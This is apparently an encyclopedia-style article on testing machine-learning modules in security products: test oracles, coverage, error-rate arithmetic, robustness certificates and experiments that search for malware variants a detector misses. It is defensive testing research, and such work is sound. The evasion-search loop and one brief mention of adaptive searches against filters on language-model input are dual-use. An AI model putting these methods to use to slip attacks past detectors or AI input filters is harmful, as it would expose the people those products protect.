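# Automated testing of machine-learning modules in security products

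## What is tested, and why ordinary software tests are not enough

A security product is software or a service that a vendor sells to detect, block or report attacks. Examples include malware scanners, network intrusion detectors, mail filters and, more recently, AI firewalls, which screen the text going into and out of a language model. Many of these products now contain a part whose behaviour was learned from data rather than written by a programmer. The term *ML (machine-learning) module* covers that part, the code that prepares its input, and the cut-off that turns its output into a verdict. To test such a module automatically, engineers use a program that feeds it inputs or disturbs the conditions it runs under, and records its output, many thousands of times and without a person watching each case. They do this because the module's mistakes can let attacks through or stop legitimate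 work.

### One file, from arrival to log

When an employee downloads a program onto an office computer running Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the client on the machine first collects facts about the file. Microsoft's documentation lists hashes (short fingerprints of the content), the name and size, the signer, the parent process and the download address. If the client cannot classify the file by itself, it sends these facts to a cloud service, which often responds within milliseconds and can request the file itself. Problems can arise even at this stage, because customers control part of the collection. If an administrator disables sample submission, the cloud service can analyse only the file's metadata. If an administrator turns off cloud protection, the client must work without the cloud service. A test result therefore applies to a *product under test*, meaning one exact version in one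 exact configuration.

The next step is feature extraction, which converts the file into numbers that a model can process. Microsoft calls the result a "featurized description" of the file. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) treats a detector as two functions in sequence. In simplified notation, score = c(e(z)), where e extracts features from the file z and c turns those features into a number between 0 and 1. A malformed file can crash the parser during extraction. Extraction can also lose information without any sign of a problem. For example, MalConv, a research model that works on raw bytes, processes only the first megabyte of a file.

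The product treats a file as malicious if its score is at or above a threshold, and as harmless if it is below. A low threshold produces more *false positives*, harmless items that the product treats as attacks, and a high one produces more *false negatives*, attacks that it misses. Engineers usually pick the threshold on a test collection, and it may not work as well on other files. Vendors publish little about their designs, so *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) imitates an industrial scanner with open parts: about 2,700 signatures (patterns that match known malware), two models that inspect a file without running it, and a third that scores the file's behaviour in an emulator that imitates Windows. One of the models, MalConv, had a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless files, but on two other collections it flagged 2.0% and 4.8% of the harmless files.

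Hand-written rules surround the model. *FDM* (Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline in which a scanner first compares a file with known signatures. If none matches, a local model scores the file, and a score above the threshold sends it to the vendor's cloud, where analysts and automated tools examine it. Confirmed threats lead to new signatures and an updated model, which the vendor pushes to every customer's machine. Rules can also combine a score with other information, and such rules depend on how the model's scores are distributed. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019), an article from the security company FireEye, gives a hypothetical web filter that raises an alert if the model puts the probability that an address is malicious above 0.9, or above 0.5 when the address is also on a blocklist. If a retrained model gives every .com address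 a somewhat higher score, the rule may need new thresholds.

The product then acts on the file. Defender can hold the file until the cloud answers or let it open during the analysis, in which case a correct verdict can arrive too late. Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, a guide for people who build or buy such systems, notes that response products generally use a model for detection and fixed rules for the reaction, because a reaction that nobody programmed could interrupt the business in unforeseen ways. Finally, the product logs the decision. Leaving the score or the model version out of the log has no immediate effect, but months later nobody can work out why the file went through.

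Other products work in much the same way on different data. An intrusion detector collects packets and network flows rather than the files the scanner collects, and a phishing filter uses the text, links and attachments of a message.

### No specification, no stable version, no neutral inputs

An ordinary software test starts from a requirement. For example, the documentation of an archive format determines what a correct unpacking program must output for a given archive, and any other output is a bug. A learned module has no such requirement to test against. Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) write in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* that developers of these systems infer the rules from training data instead of writing them as program code. Rhode concludes that no human needs to know the input-output mappings that make up the model. A reviewer can read all the code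 that runs a neural network, find no faults, and still not know whether the network will flag a particular installer.

Machine-learning modules are tested against labelled examples instead of a specification, and the labels depend on a convention that somebody chose. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of Android apps labelled with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus engines. One collection counts an app as malware if at least ten engines flag it, the other if at least four do, and both count an app as benign only if none does. An app flagged by six engines is malware in one collection and belongs to neither class in the other. Deciding which output is right is called the *test-oracle* problem, and it limits what any test of such a module can prove.

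Retraining makes testing harder because it adjusts the model as a whole, so any output can change, including outputs that had been right for years. In ordinary software, a programmer who changes one function can usually trace which other parts call it and test those again. Developers can hardly avoid retraining, however, because about 450,000 new malware samples appear each day, according to an AV-TEST Institute count cited by Ghiani and colleagues.

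Krisiloff measured the effect on EMBER, a public collection of 1.1 million Windows files. He trained a classifier on files from January to August 2017, ran it on files from September and October as if in production, and retrained it with its mistakes added to the training data. He then compared both versions on files from November and December. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version got 246 files wrong that the old one had got right (0.12% of the test set), and a customer who encountered one of those files would be worse off. Since accuracy rose by 0.23 points overall, about 0.35% of the files must have gone from wrong to right, roughly three corrections for each new mistake.

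Ghiani and colleagues express the same point as a formula. The *negative flip rate* is the share of items that go from right to wrong after an update, and the positive flip rate is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the positive rate minus the negative rate, so an update that breaks one item in ten can have the same effect on accuracy as one that breaks three in ten, provided the second also repairs two more in ten. In their experiments, up to 3–6% of previously detected malware went undetected after an update. A training method that penalises such reversals cut the figure by up to half. Krisiloff got a similar improvement by adding to the old model instead of training a new one, which left 113 new errors instead of 246. Neither method eliminated the new errors, so a tester has to compare versions item by item. The problem is also known in industry, where a 2021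 US patent, *Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, covers a procedure for finding files on which the old and new versions of a threat model disagree and deciding how to handle each one.

The third difficulty is the attacker. Much of ordinary reliability testing draws inputs that resemble normal use and estimates how often the software fails. A fault that appears once in ten thousand uses then counts as small, but an attacker chooses the input and will always choose one that triggers the fault. *Evasion* means changing an attack so that the detector misses it while the attack still works, and it is easy to practise on software that anyone can install. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) acknowledges that attackers can take a local client and test its models all day without the company's knowledge. The article uses this to argue for keeping the stronger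 models in the cloud, where they are harder to evade. Microsoft is defending its own design, but the point about the local client holds regardless. A 99% detection rate on a sample of last year's malware is an average over files that were mostly written without this detector in mind.

### Bugs, model errors and product failures

"The scanner failed" can mean things that call for quite different tests.

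A *vulnerability* is a defect in the code that lets an attacker make the software do something its developers did not intend. For example, a document parser might run an attacker's instructions when it reads an oversized field. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI security project OWASP AI Exchange, classes document parsers as ordinary attack surface that needs conventional security testing, regardless of the model behind them. An *error of the model* is a wrong verdict from code that runs exactly as written, so there is no faulty line to patch. A *failure of the whole product* occurs when an attack succeeds or legitimate work stops on a system where the product is in use.

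A model error need not become a product failure, because a signature or a monitor of running programs may catch what the model missed. The reverse also happens, and Ponte and colleagues have the numbers. About one file in five in their experiment (19% in one collection, 20% in the other) caused an analysis error somewhere in the pipeline, mostly in the emulator. A product has to do something with such a file. It can *fail open* and let it through, or *fail closed* and block it. The researchers computed the results both ways, with the same models and the same files:

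| Collection | Policy for analysis errors | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | fail open | 94% | 4.1% |
| First | fail closed | 97% | 38% |
| Second | fail open | 89% | 6.4% |
| Second | fail closed | 96% | 26% |

The jump from 4.1% to 38% comes from a product decision, not from a change in any model's answers. Ponte and colleagues recommend failing open because most of the files that broke the analysis were harmless, and that seems right for an office where people need to get work done. But failing open reduces detection more for some kinds of malware than for others. Detection of keyloggers, programs that record what a user types, was 81% under the closed policy and 52% under the open one. Also, nobody had built the test files to exploit the policy. An attacker who learned what makes the emulator crash would face one fewer obstacle.

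OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes among conventional security testing, validation of the model's performance on representative data, and simulated attacks on the model. The last two check for model errors, but even good results on both leave the product's own decisions untested unless the tester works through the product's interface. For prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will process), the guide recommends sending the attack to the system's interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters used in production.

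### What an error rate means when attacks are rare

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alert. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that raise one. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern real attacks. Analysts notice precision most, because it determines how much of their working day they spend on false alarms.

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them from attacks, and the detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

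| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The analysts receive about 1,099 alerts, and 99 of them are real. Precision is 99/1,099, or about 9%. In general, with detection rate D, false-positive rate F and a share π of attacks among all events,

precision = Dπ / (Dπ + F(1 − π)).

Raising D to 100% increases precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half of the alerts real, the vendor would have to reduce F to about 0.01%, a tenth of what it was. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the factor that limits the performance of intrusion detectors in general.

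The same arithmetic explains why a detector can look excellent in a published test. On 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the detector above would raise 990 true alerts and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. Test collections often do contain a far higher share of attacks than real network traffic. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) covers flooding attacks on industrial networks and uses one test set in which a third of the examples are attacks. On that set, its hybrid detector reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of detection rate and precision) of 99.36%, with a false-positive rate of 0.61%. At 340 decisions a second, the flow rate on the paper's testbed, that rate would produce about two false alerts every second on a network with no attacks. The paper includes the formula for this correction.

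Field data show a similar pattern. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites a measurement from one large operations centre, where analysts review alerts and only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is far below the 9% in the example, though it comes from a single site. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of hand-written detection rules at another centre, also found that a significant majority of alerts were unrelated to any security incident. The centre counts only events with a security impact as incidents, so some of those alerts may have correctly reported attacks that had no impact. Because these rules were hand-written, the problem is not limited to machine learning.

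### Who answers, and on what evidence

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a system's behaviour to those entitled to an explanation, and to bear consequences for it. For a malware scanner, that party may be the vendor that trained the model or the customer that switched off the cloud service. A client, an auditor or a court may demand the explanation, and the consequences range from a compulsory repair to damages, depending on the applicable legal duties. Rhode expects outside auditors to need the logs of such systems and their past inputs and outputs, which is one reason to keep test records as carefully as test scores.

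Evidence on how these modules behave comes from theory, controlled experiments on models and pipelines, audits of published evaluations, interviews with practitioners, independent tests of shipped products, and incident reports. Experimenters can change one thing at a time but seldom have access to the commercial product, while incident reports describe the real product under uncontrolled conditions.

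## What theory says a test can establish

Some limits on what a test can prove follow from logic and probability, so they apply to every product. The most basic is the test-oracle problem. An *oracle* for a malware scanner would be a person or program that knows whether each file is malicious, which is the question the scanner was built to answer. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, an early paper on testing neural networks automatically, note that even a security professional has trouble classifying a program without running it. Running and watching every program in a sandbox (an isolated machine) is too slow for large collections. Language models add to the problem because, as Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, the same input may produce different outputs, and correct behaviour can often be defined only statistically.

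### Working without a known right answer

Most testers start from labelled samples, which are files that someone has already classified. Good labels take a lot of manual work. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, give this as a reason why their tool, IBM's AITEST, also checks properties that need no labels. Labels based on how many VirusTotal engines flag an app, like those in Ghiani and colleagues' Android collections, take less work, but a test against them measures agreement with existing scanners. If a detector correctly flags a malicious app that no engine has flagged yet, the test records a false positive.

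*Differential testing* means giving the same input to several detectors, or to two versions of one detector, and looking for disagreement. If one detector classifies a file as malicious and another classifies it as harmless, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell without a label. Krisiloff's item-by-item comparison of an old and a retrained classifier is differential testing in this sense, although he also had labels. Without labels, a disagreement does not show which detector is wrong. When Pei and colleagues need a label, they use the majority classification, assuming it is more likely to be right.

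Differential testing cannot reveal a mistake that all the detectors share. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. The size of the problem depends on how independent the detectors are. If three detectors each miss 5% of malware and their misses are independent, all three miss about one in 8,000 malicious files (0.05³ = 0.000125). If they learned from the same samples and use the same features, the share of malware that all three miss could approach 5%, and differential testing would find almost none of their misses.

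A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the output should behave when the tester changes the input in a known way. The tester does not need to know the right output for either input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives an example from DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software. When the tester alters a road image slightly, the steering error should stay within λ times the mean squared error on the original image, where the tester picks λ. AITEST applies the idea to text. It inserts typing errors, changes the tense of a sentence, or translates the sentence into 20 languages and back, and it records a failure if the classifier's label changes. Because a single input cannot pass or fail alone in these tests, Aggarwal and colleagues define a test case as a set of samples with any reference values it needs. They report that the text tests found problems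 in all six client models they examined, but they do not describe the problems because of client confidentiality.

### A relation for malware, and where it fails

A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small loader, which restores the program in memory when somebody runs it. Repacking a malicious program changes nearly every byte of the file but should leave its behaviour alone. This suggests a relation for a scanner. Let z be a malicious file, T(z) the repacked version, s the score and t the threshold. Then

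if T(z) behaves as z does, and s(z) ≥ t, then s(T(z)) ≥ t.

To use the relation, a tester takes a malicious file that the scanner detects, repacks it, and runs both versions in a sandbox to compare the files they write and the connections they open. If the behaviour matches, the tester scans the repacked file, and the scanner fails the test if it classifies that file as harmless. With twenty packers, a tester can get twenty tests from one sample without labelling any new files.

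The assumption that packing a malicious file should not change the scanner's verdict can itself be wrong, and the test then reports a failure where the scanner was right. Packing sometimes breaks a program, and a file that crashes on start does no harm, so a harmless verdict may be correct. The tester therefore runs the original and packed files in a sandbox and compares recordings of their behaviour. However, some malware stays idle when it detects that it is being observed, in which case the recordings match because neither file did anything. More generally, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike on all inputs, so matching recordings are evidence of equal behaviour but not proof.

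The label on the original file can be wrong as well. Suppose scanners flagged a harmless installer only because it came in a packer that criminals often use. When the tester repacks it with an ordinary packer, the verdict changes to harmless. This is a failure under the relation, even though the new verdict is correct.

The reverse relation, that repacking a harmless file must not cause it to be classified as malicious, is weaker still. Packing hides a program's content, and a company may reasonably want to block any program it cannot inspect, so whether the block is a mistake depends on the company's policy. One of AITEST's relations for forecasting models depends on a similar judgement. The test shifts the data far outside the training range and records a failure if the forecasting error does not rise much. The designers reason that the model must then be normalising its input, which they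 consider incorrect, but another customer might want that behaviour.

Even a correct relation tests only consistency. A scanner that flags every file satisfies the repacking relation, so the tester must also measure false positives on harmless files.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

An oracle determines whether a test passed, but not how much of the module the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, engineers often measure this by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because almost every input runs the same code. Ten randomly chosen inputs reached 100% code coverage on each of the 15 networks that Pei and colleagues examined.

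They proposed *neuron coverage* instead. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network, and the tester considers it activated if its output exceeds a chosen value t. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

coverage = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|.

The formula printed in the paper has "for all x" where the accompanying text has "at least one". Taken literally, the formula would make coverage fall as tests were added. Coverage also depends heavily on t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network of six neurons in which the same input produces 67% coverage with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75.

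DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It starts from an unlabelled input x that several networks place in the same class c. It picks one network, F_j, at random, and an inactive neuron whose output is f_n(x). It then changes x step by step to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x),

where the sum runs over all networks except F_j, and F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The sum keeps the other networks at their original answer, the term with λ₁ pushes the chosen network away from it, and the term with λ₂ activates the neuron. Because these functions are differentiable, the program can calculate which small change to x increases the total fastest. It repeats the step until the networks disagree. Rules for each type of input keep the changes plausible. For Android apps, DeepXplore may only add entries to the manifest, the file in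 which an app declares its permissions and components, so that the app's code and existing permissions stay intact.

Six of the tested networks were malware detectors. The researchers started from 2,000 randomly chosen inputs for each run:

| Detector | Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Disagreements found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDF 1 | 200, 200 | 96.15% | 1,103 |
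| PDF 2 | 200, 200, 200 | 96.25% | 789 |
| PDF 3 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 96.47% | 1,253 |
| Android 1 | 200, 200 | 98.6% | 2,000 |
| Android 2 | 50, 50 | 96.82% | 2,000 |
| Android 3 | 200, 10 | 92.66% | 2,000 |

These figures show that detectors with good accuracy on ordinary data can disagree on inputs close to that data, and that a program can find such inputs quickly. It found the first disagreement between the PDF detectors in well under a second. The figures are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the search changed feature values rather than files. In one malicious PDF example, it raised the feature for file size from 1 to 34 and the count of actions from 0 to 21. An attacker would still have to build a working document with those values.

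The PDF detectors were also less independent than the method assumes. All three used the same 17,205 training documents and the same 135 features, but had different numbers of layers. If a kind of attack does not affect any of those features, none of the three can detect it, and comparing them will not reveal that they miss it.

The paper's results also give a reason to doubt coverage as a stopping rule. The complete PDF test set reached 100% neuron coverage, yet DeepXplore still found hundreds of disagreements when it started from files in that set. When the researchers removed the coverage term from the search on images of handwritten digits, they found more disagreements (871 instead of 776 in one run, with similar gaps in two others). Images generated with the term were further from the originals, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity and consider worth finding fewer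 disagreements.

### Does coverage predict fault-finding?

Harel-Canada and colleagues later tested the assumption that a set of tests with higher coverage finds more defects. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks by extending two standard attack algorithms to raise neuron coverage. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the number of defects found, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural inputs, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

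Other studies support the same conclusion. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of a network's robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and measured a more elaborate criterion, Sign-Sign Coverage. Its correlation with the share of adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) was −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several criteria with the number of faults found and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

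*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the earlier successes probably came from searching for errors rather than from raising coverage. Tools like DeepXplore do both at the same time. DeepXplore's results without the coverage term fit this explanation.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) defend coverage in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, arguing that its critics measured the wrong thing because coverage and fault-finding are different properties. A single test can expose a bug while covering little of a program, and a broad collection of routine tests can cover much of it without exposing any. They also object that researchers have judged coverage criteria almost entirely on adversarial examples, ignoring mistakes in training code and badly chosen settings. They instead planted such mistakes in copies of an image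 classifier and counted how many of the 101 faulty copies a test set could distinguish from the original. The ordinary test set exposed 44, and a set with small adversarial changes that did not alter the original model's answers exposed 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the assumption in earlier work that the altered set must be weaker.

Kim and colleagues defend only some criteria. They require that adding a test never lowers coverage, that the order of the tests does not matter, and that the measure has a known maximum, so that testers can set a target. NLC, a newer metric that uses the variance of neuron outputs, fails these requirements. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order. When Kim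 and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.

Coverage also has some experimental support. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that coverage-driven testing finds fewer defects than a search that follows the network's gradients. But retraining on the output of the gradient search did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two methods seem to find different defects. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a positive correlation between the coverage of "critical pathways" through a network and the rate of failed tests. However, its purpose is to locate faults, not to decide when a collection of tests is large enough.

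For security products, the critics have the better case. Kim and colleagues argue explicitly from the viewpoint of functional testing, not security testing, and the adversarial inputs they call overused are the ones that matter most in security. Still, nearly all the evidence on either side comes from images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* counts 64 studies that used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only a small fraction that used data such as PDF documents or mobile apps. Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC is useless", only that raising it is a poor objective. Testers can reasonably use coverage to find large parts of a module that no test has touched, but high coverage is not evidence that the module has few faults.

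Testers also cannot measure neuron coverage in a product whose model they cannot inspect. AITEST instead trains a decision tree to imitate the model and spreads its tests evenly over the tree's branches. On average, its tests cover 50% more of those branches than random data does, but this measures coverage of the tree rather than the model itself.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Random sampling gives a more definite result than coverage. Suppose a module fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same population. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean result would have been surprising, so the tester can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The limit is where

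(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the tester needs roughly 4,700 tests to support the same 0.1% bound. The same arithmetic applies when an experimenter samples faults to inject, or repeats a test on a product whose output varies.

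A bound of 0.1% may be too loose. The earlier example network needed a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and to support that rate the tester must see 30,000 harmless events in a row without a false alert.

The bound also depends on conditions that security tests often violate:

- **Independence.** Malware comes in families of similar files. If 3,000 samples belong to 30 families, and the detector catches either all of a family or none of it, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.
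- **A reliable oracle.** If the oracle notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- **The right population.** A collection that leaves out apps flagged by a few VirusTotal engines leaves out the disputed cases. The bound then covers only the clearer ones.

An attacker deliberately breaks the last condition. Suppose the module fails on one in 100,000 files in the population the tester sampled from. A test of 3,000 random files then has a 97% chance of including none that fail. But an attacker who finds one can send it to every customer, and the module will fail on 100% of the attacker's files. The test was sound, but its result applies only to the population the tester sampled from.

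Finding a file that evades a detector can take little skill. If each variant of an attack independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tries 3,000 variants without feedback from the detector has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A tester needs about the same number of tests, all without a miss, to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Attackers who use the detector's feedback to guide an automated search usually need fewer attempts.

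Retraining causes a separate problem, because the bound applies only to the version the tester examined. If a tester has shown that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, and the update breaks 0.12% of them, as in Krisiloff's experiment, the new version could fail on up to 0.22%. To keep the claim of 0.1%, the tester has to run new tests. The vendor of a product built on a language model may not notice that new tests are needed. Zhou warns that a provider's model update, or a change in the documents the product retrieves, can alter the product's behaviour without any visible change to its own code.

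### Certificates for a bounded number of edits

A *robustness certificate* guarantees that a classifier's verdict on a given file stays the same for every version of the file within a radius of r edits, including versions nobody has tested. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. An attacker would therefore need more than r edits to change the verdict.

*RS-Del* (2023) obtains such certificates by random deletion. The classifier does not process the file directly. A program makes many copies, deletes each byte of each copy with probability d, and lets a base model classify what remains. The majority decides the verdict. The guarantee follows from a short argument. If an attacker makes r edits, there is a chance of at least dʳ that the deletions remove every byte the edits affected. In that case the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attack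 can therefore reduce the share of copies classified as malicious by at most 1 − dʳ. If that share was q, the verdict stays malicious as long as

q − (1 − dʳ) > 1/2.

With d = 99.5%, the certificate covers up to 138 edits if every copy is classified as malicious and up to 119 if 95% are. In practice the program estimates q from a finite sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

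By the same formula, covering more edits requires deleting more of the file, which leaves the base model less to classify. At d = 99.5%, about 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file remain. To cover 1,000 edits, d must exceed 99.93%, which leaves about 700 bytes, and for 10,000 edits it leaves about 70. At some point too little remains to tell malware from anything else. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test files that the classifier gets right and for which the certificate reaches the stated radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites 91% for the deletion method at a radius of 128 bytes. Classifying many copies of every file also takes computing time, which matters for a scanner that must finish before the user opens the file.

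According to the same paper, many attackers can make changes larger than the 128-byte radius, and known attacks get past the classifier this way. Repacking a program, as in the relation above, also exceeds the radius. One alternative is to split the file into fixed blocks, classify each block separately and count the votes. Overwriting k blocks can then change at most k votes, however many bytes those blocks contain, so the verdict stays malicious if the malicious votes lead by more than 2k. This protects against a large change in one place, but not against small changes spread over the whole file.

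A certificate also does not establish that the original verdict was correct. If the classifier misses a malicious file, the certificate can guarantee that it will miss every close variant too. Some small edits should change the verdict. Replacing one web address in a harmless updater so that it downloads malware takes far fewer than 128 edits, and a classifier certified to give both versions the same verdict will get one of them wrong. The guarantee also applies only to one trained model, not the product around it, so it does not cover a file that gets through by crashing the parser in a product that fails open.

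## Experiments that search for attacks a detector misses

A certificate covers only small changes to a file, and attackers often make large ones. To find out what larger changes do, experimenters take malware that a detector catches and have a program look for a version that the detector misses. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware campaigns, describes the search as a loop that generates variants, tries them on the detector, and uses the results to choose the next change. As a test procedure, it has six steps:

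1. Choose a malicious sample that the detector catches.
2. Make a change that should not affect what the sample does.
3. Submit the new version to the detector and record the score or verdict.
4. Keep the change if it lowered the score, then return to step 2 until the detector misses the sample or the budget runs out.
5. Run the final version in a sandbox to confirm that it still works.
6. Record the cost in queries, changes and computing time.

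Without step 1, the experiment would count a sample that the detector had always missed as a successful evasion, and without step 5 it would also count a broken file. *Tarallo* (2025), a paper on attacking detectors that monitor program behaviour, re-ran its modified malware and found that the original function had survived in 89% of cases. A test without that check could have counted some of the other 11% as evasions. An evasion rate means little without the attack's budget, because a bigger budget can only raise the rate.

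A search that finds no evasions does not prove that the detector has no gaps. *Phantomware* points out that no search can succeed if the detector flags every working variant of a malicious program. But a search that is too weak also finds nothing, and the tester cannot tell the two cases apart from that result alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that some published defences against altered inputs resisted the standard attacks only because they disrupted a calculation those attacks relied on. The researchers adapted their attacks to this weakness and defeated seven of the nine defences they examined. Similarly, for filters that screen the text going into a language model, a search that adapts to the filter can find misses that a fixed set of known attacks does not contain.

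### What the tester can see

A tester with *full access* (white-box access) has the model's parameters and can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect the score. A tester with *query access* (black-box access) can only submit samples and read the results, so the search program works by trial and error. It may use reinforcement learning or evolutionary algorithms, which *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists among the techniques of existing tools. A score helps such a search far more than a verdict alone, because most single changes leave the verdict the same.

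In a *transfer attack*, the tester trains a substitute model on similar data, finds samples that evade it, and then submits those samples to the real detector. The tester does not need the real detector during the search. The attack works when the two models make the same mistakes.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system "invisible" if ordinary users do not see its output directly. For example, an employee whose traffic passes through an intrusion detector may learn nothing about its decisions, or may learn much later that an administrator has blocked a machine. The vendor has full access to its own model, so it can test against an attacker who has obtained the parameters. A test that only queries the model is closer to what someone could do with a purchased copy of the product. If a report gives an evasion rate without the level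 of access, readers cannot tell which of these attackers the rate applies to.

### Changing features is easier than changing files

Many experiments change the extracted features directly instead of modifying the file. In the notation used earlier, a detector computes c(e(z)), where z is a file and x = e(z) are its features. These experiments search for a change δ that brings c(x + δ) below the threshold. However, there may be no file with the features x + δ. For example, the features of a network connection might include the total number of bytes, the number of packets and the average packet size. In real traffic, the average cannot change while the other two stay the same.

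In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analysed how changing a detector's input features differs from changing the file itself. They point out that a change to one feature usually brings others with it. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a total of 0 or more. A malicious app has a total of 0.5, and adding a certain function call would contribute −0.7, lowering the total to −0.2. But the call also needs valid parameters and imported code. If these contribute +0.3, the total is 0.1 and the detector still flags the app. The modified file has the features x + δ + η, where x is the original features, δ is the intended change and η is the *side-effect features*. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it can help or hinder the attack.

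In Pierazzi and colleagues' framework, a valid attack uses only changes that the attacker can actually make, preserves the malicious function, looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and survives preprocessing. A tool that strips unused code, for example, might undo the attacker's changes before the model receives the program. They count the function as preserved if the original and modified programs pass the same automated tests, which can miss changes in function that they don't cover.

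They also prove that an evading file can exist only if an evading set of feature values exists within the limits that apply to real files. Proving that there is no such set therefore rules out the attack. They show that finding one does not prove the attack is possible unless the attacker can produce any permitted combination of feature values. Someone who alters an image can do this because they can set every pixel separately, but it is rarely possible in software.

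The gap makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Pierazzi and colleagues, with full knowledge of the detectors, added code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded DREBIN, a widely used research detector, and a hardened version of it. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average. *DroidBreaker* (2026) nevertheless disputes that the problem of making working evasive apps is solved, because earlier studies often did not fully test whether the apps worked, and few released their code. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports a similar omission in research on intrusion detectors, where studies that altered real packets had not evaluated whether the attacks still did harm.

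Defenders can also use the limits on how attackers can change real files. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, while removing certain imports requires the source code, which an attacker who bought the malware may not have. The paper proves that monotonic models, whose score never falls when a feature increases, can be robust to a stated set of changes. If an attacker can only add content, and added content can only increase features, the attacker cannot push the score below the detection threshold.

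### From evasion contests to robustness contests

Public toolkits now automate much of this work, and competitions have tested both attackers and detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues studied an earlier contest run by technology companies in which participants tried to evade machine-learning detectors. They stress that time and knowledge of the field were important for finding attacks that needed few queries.

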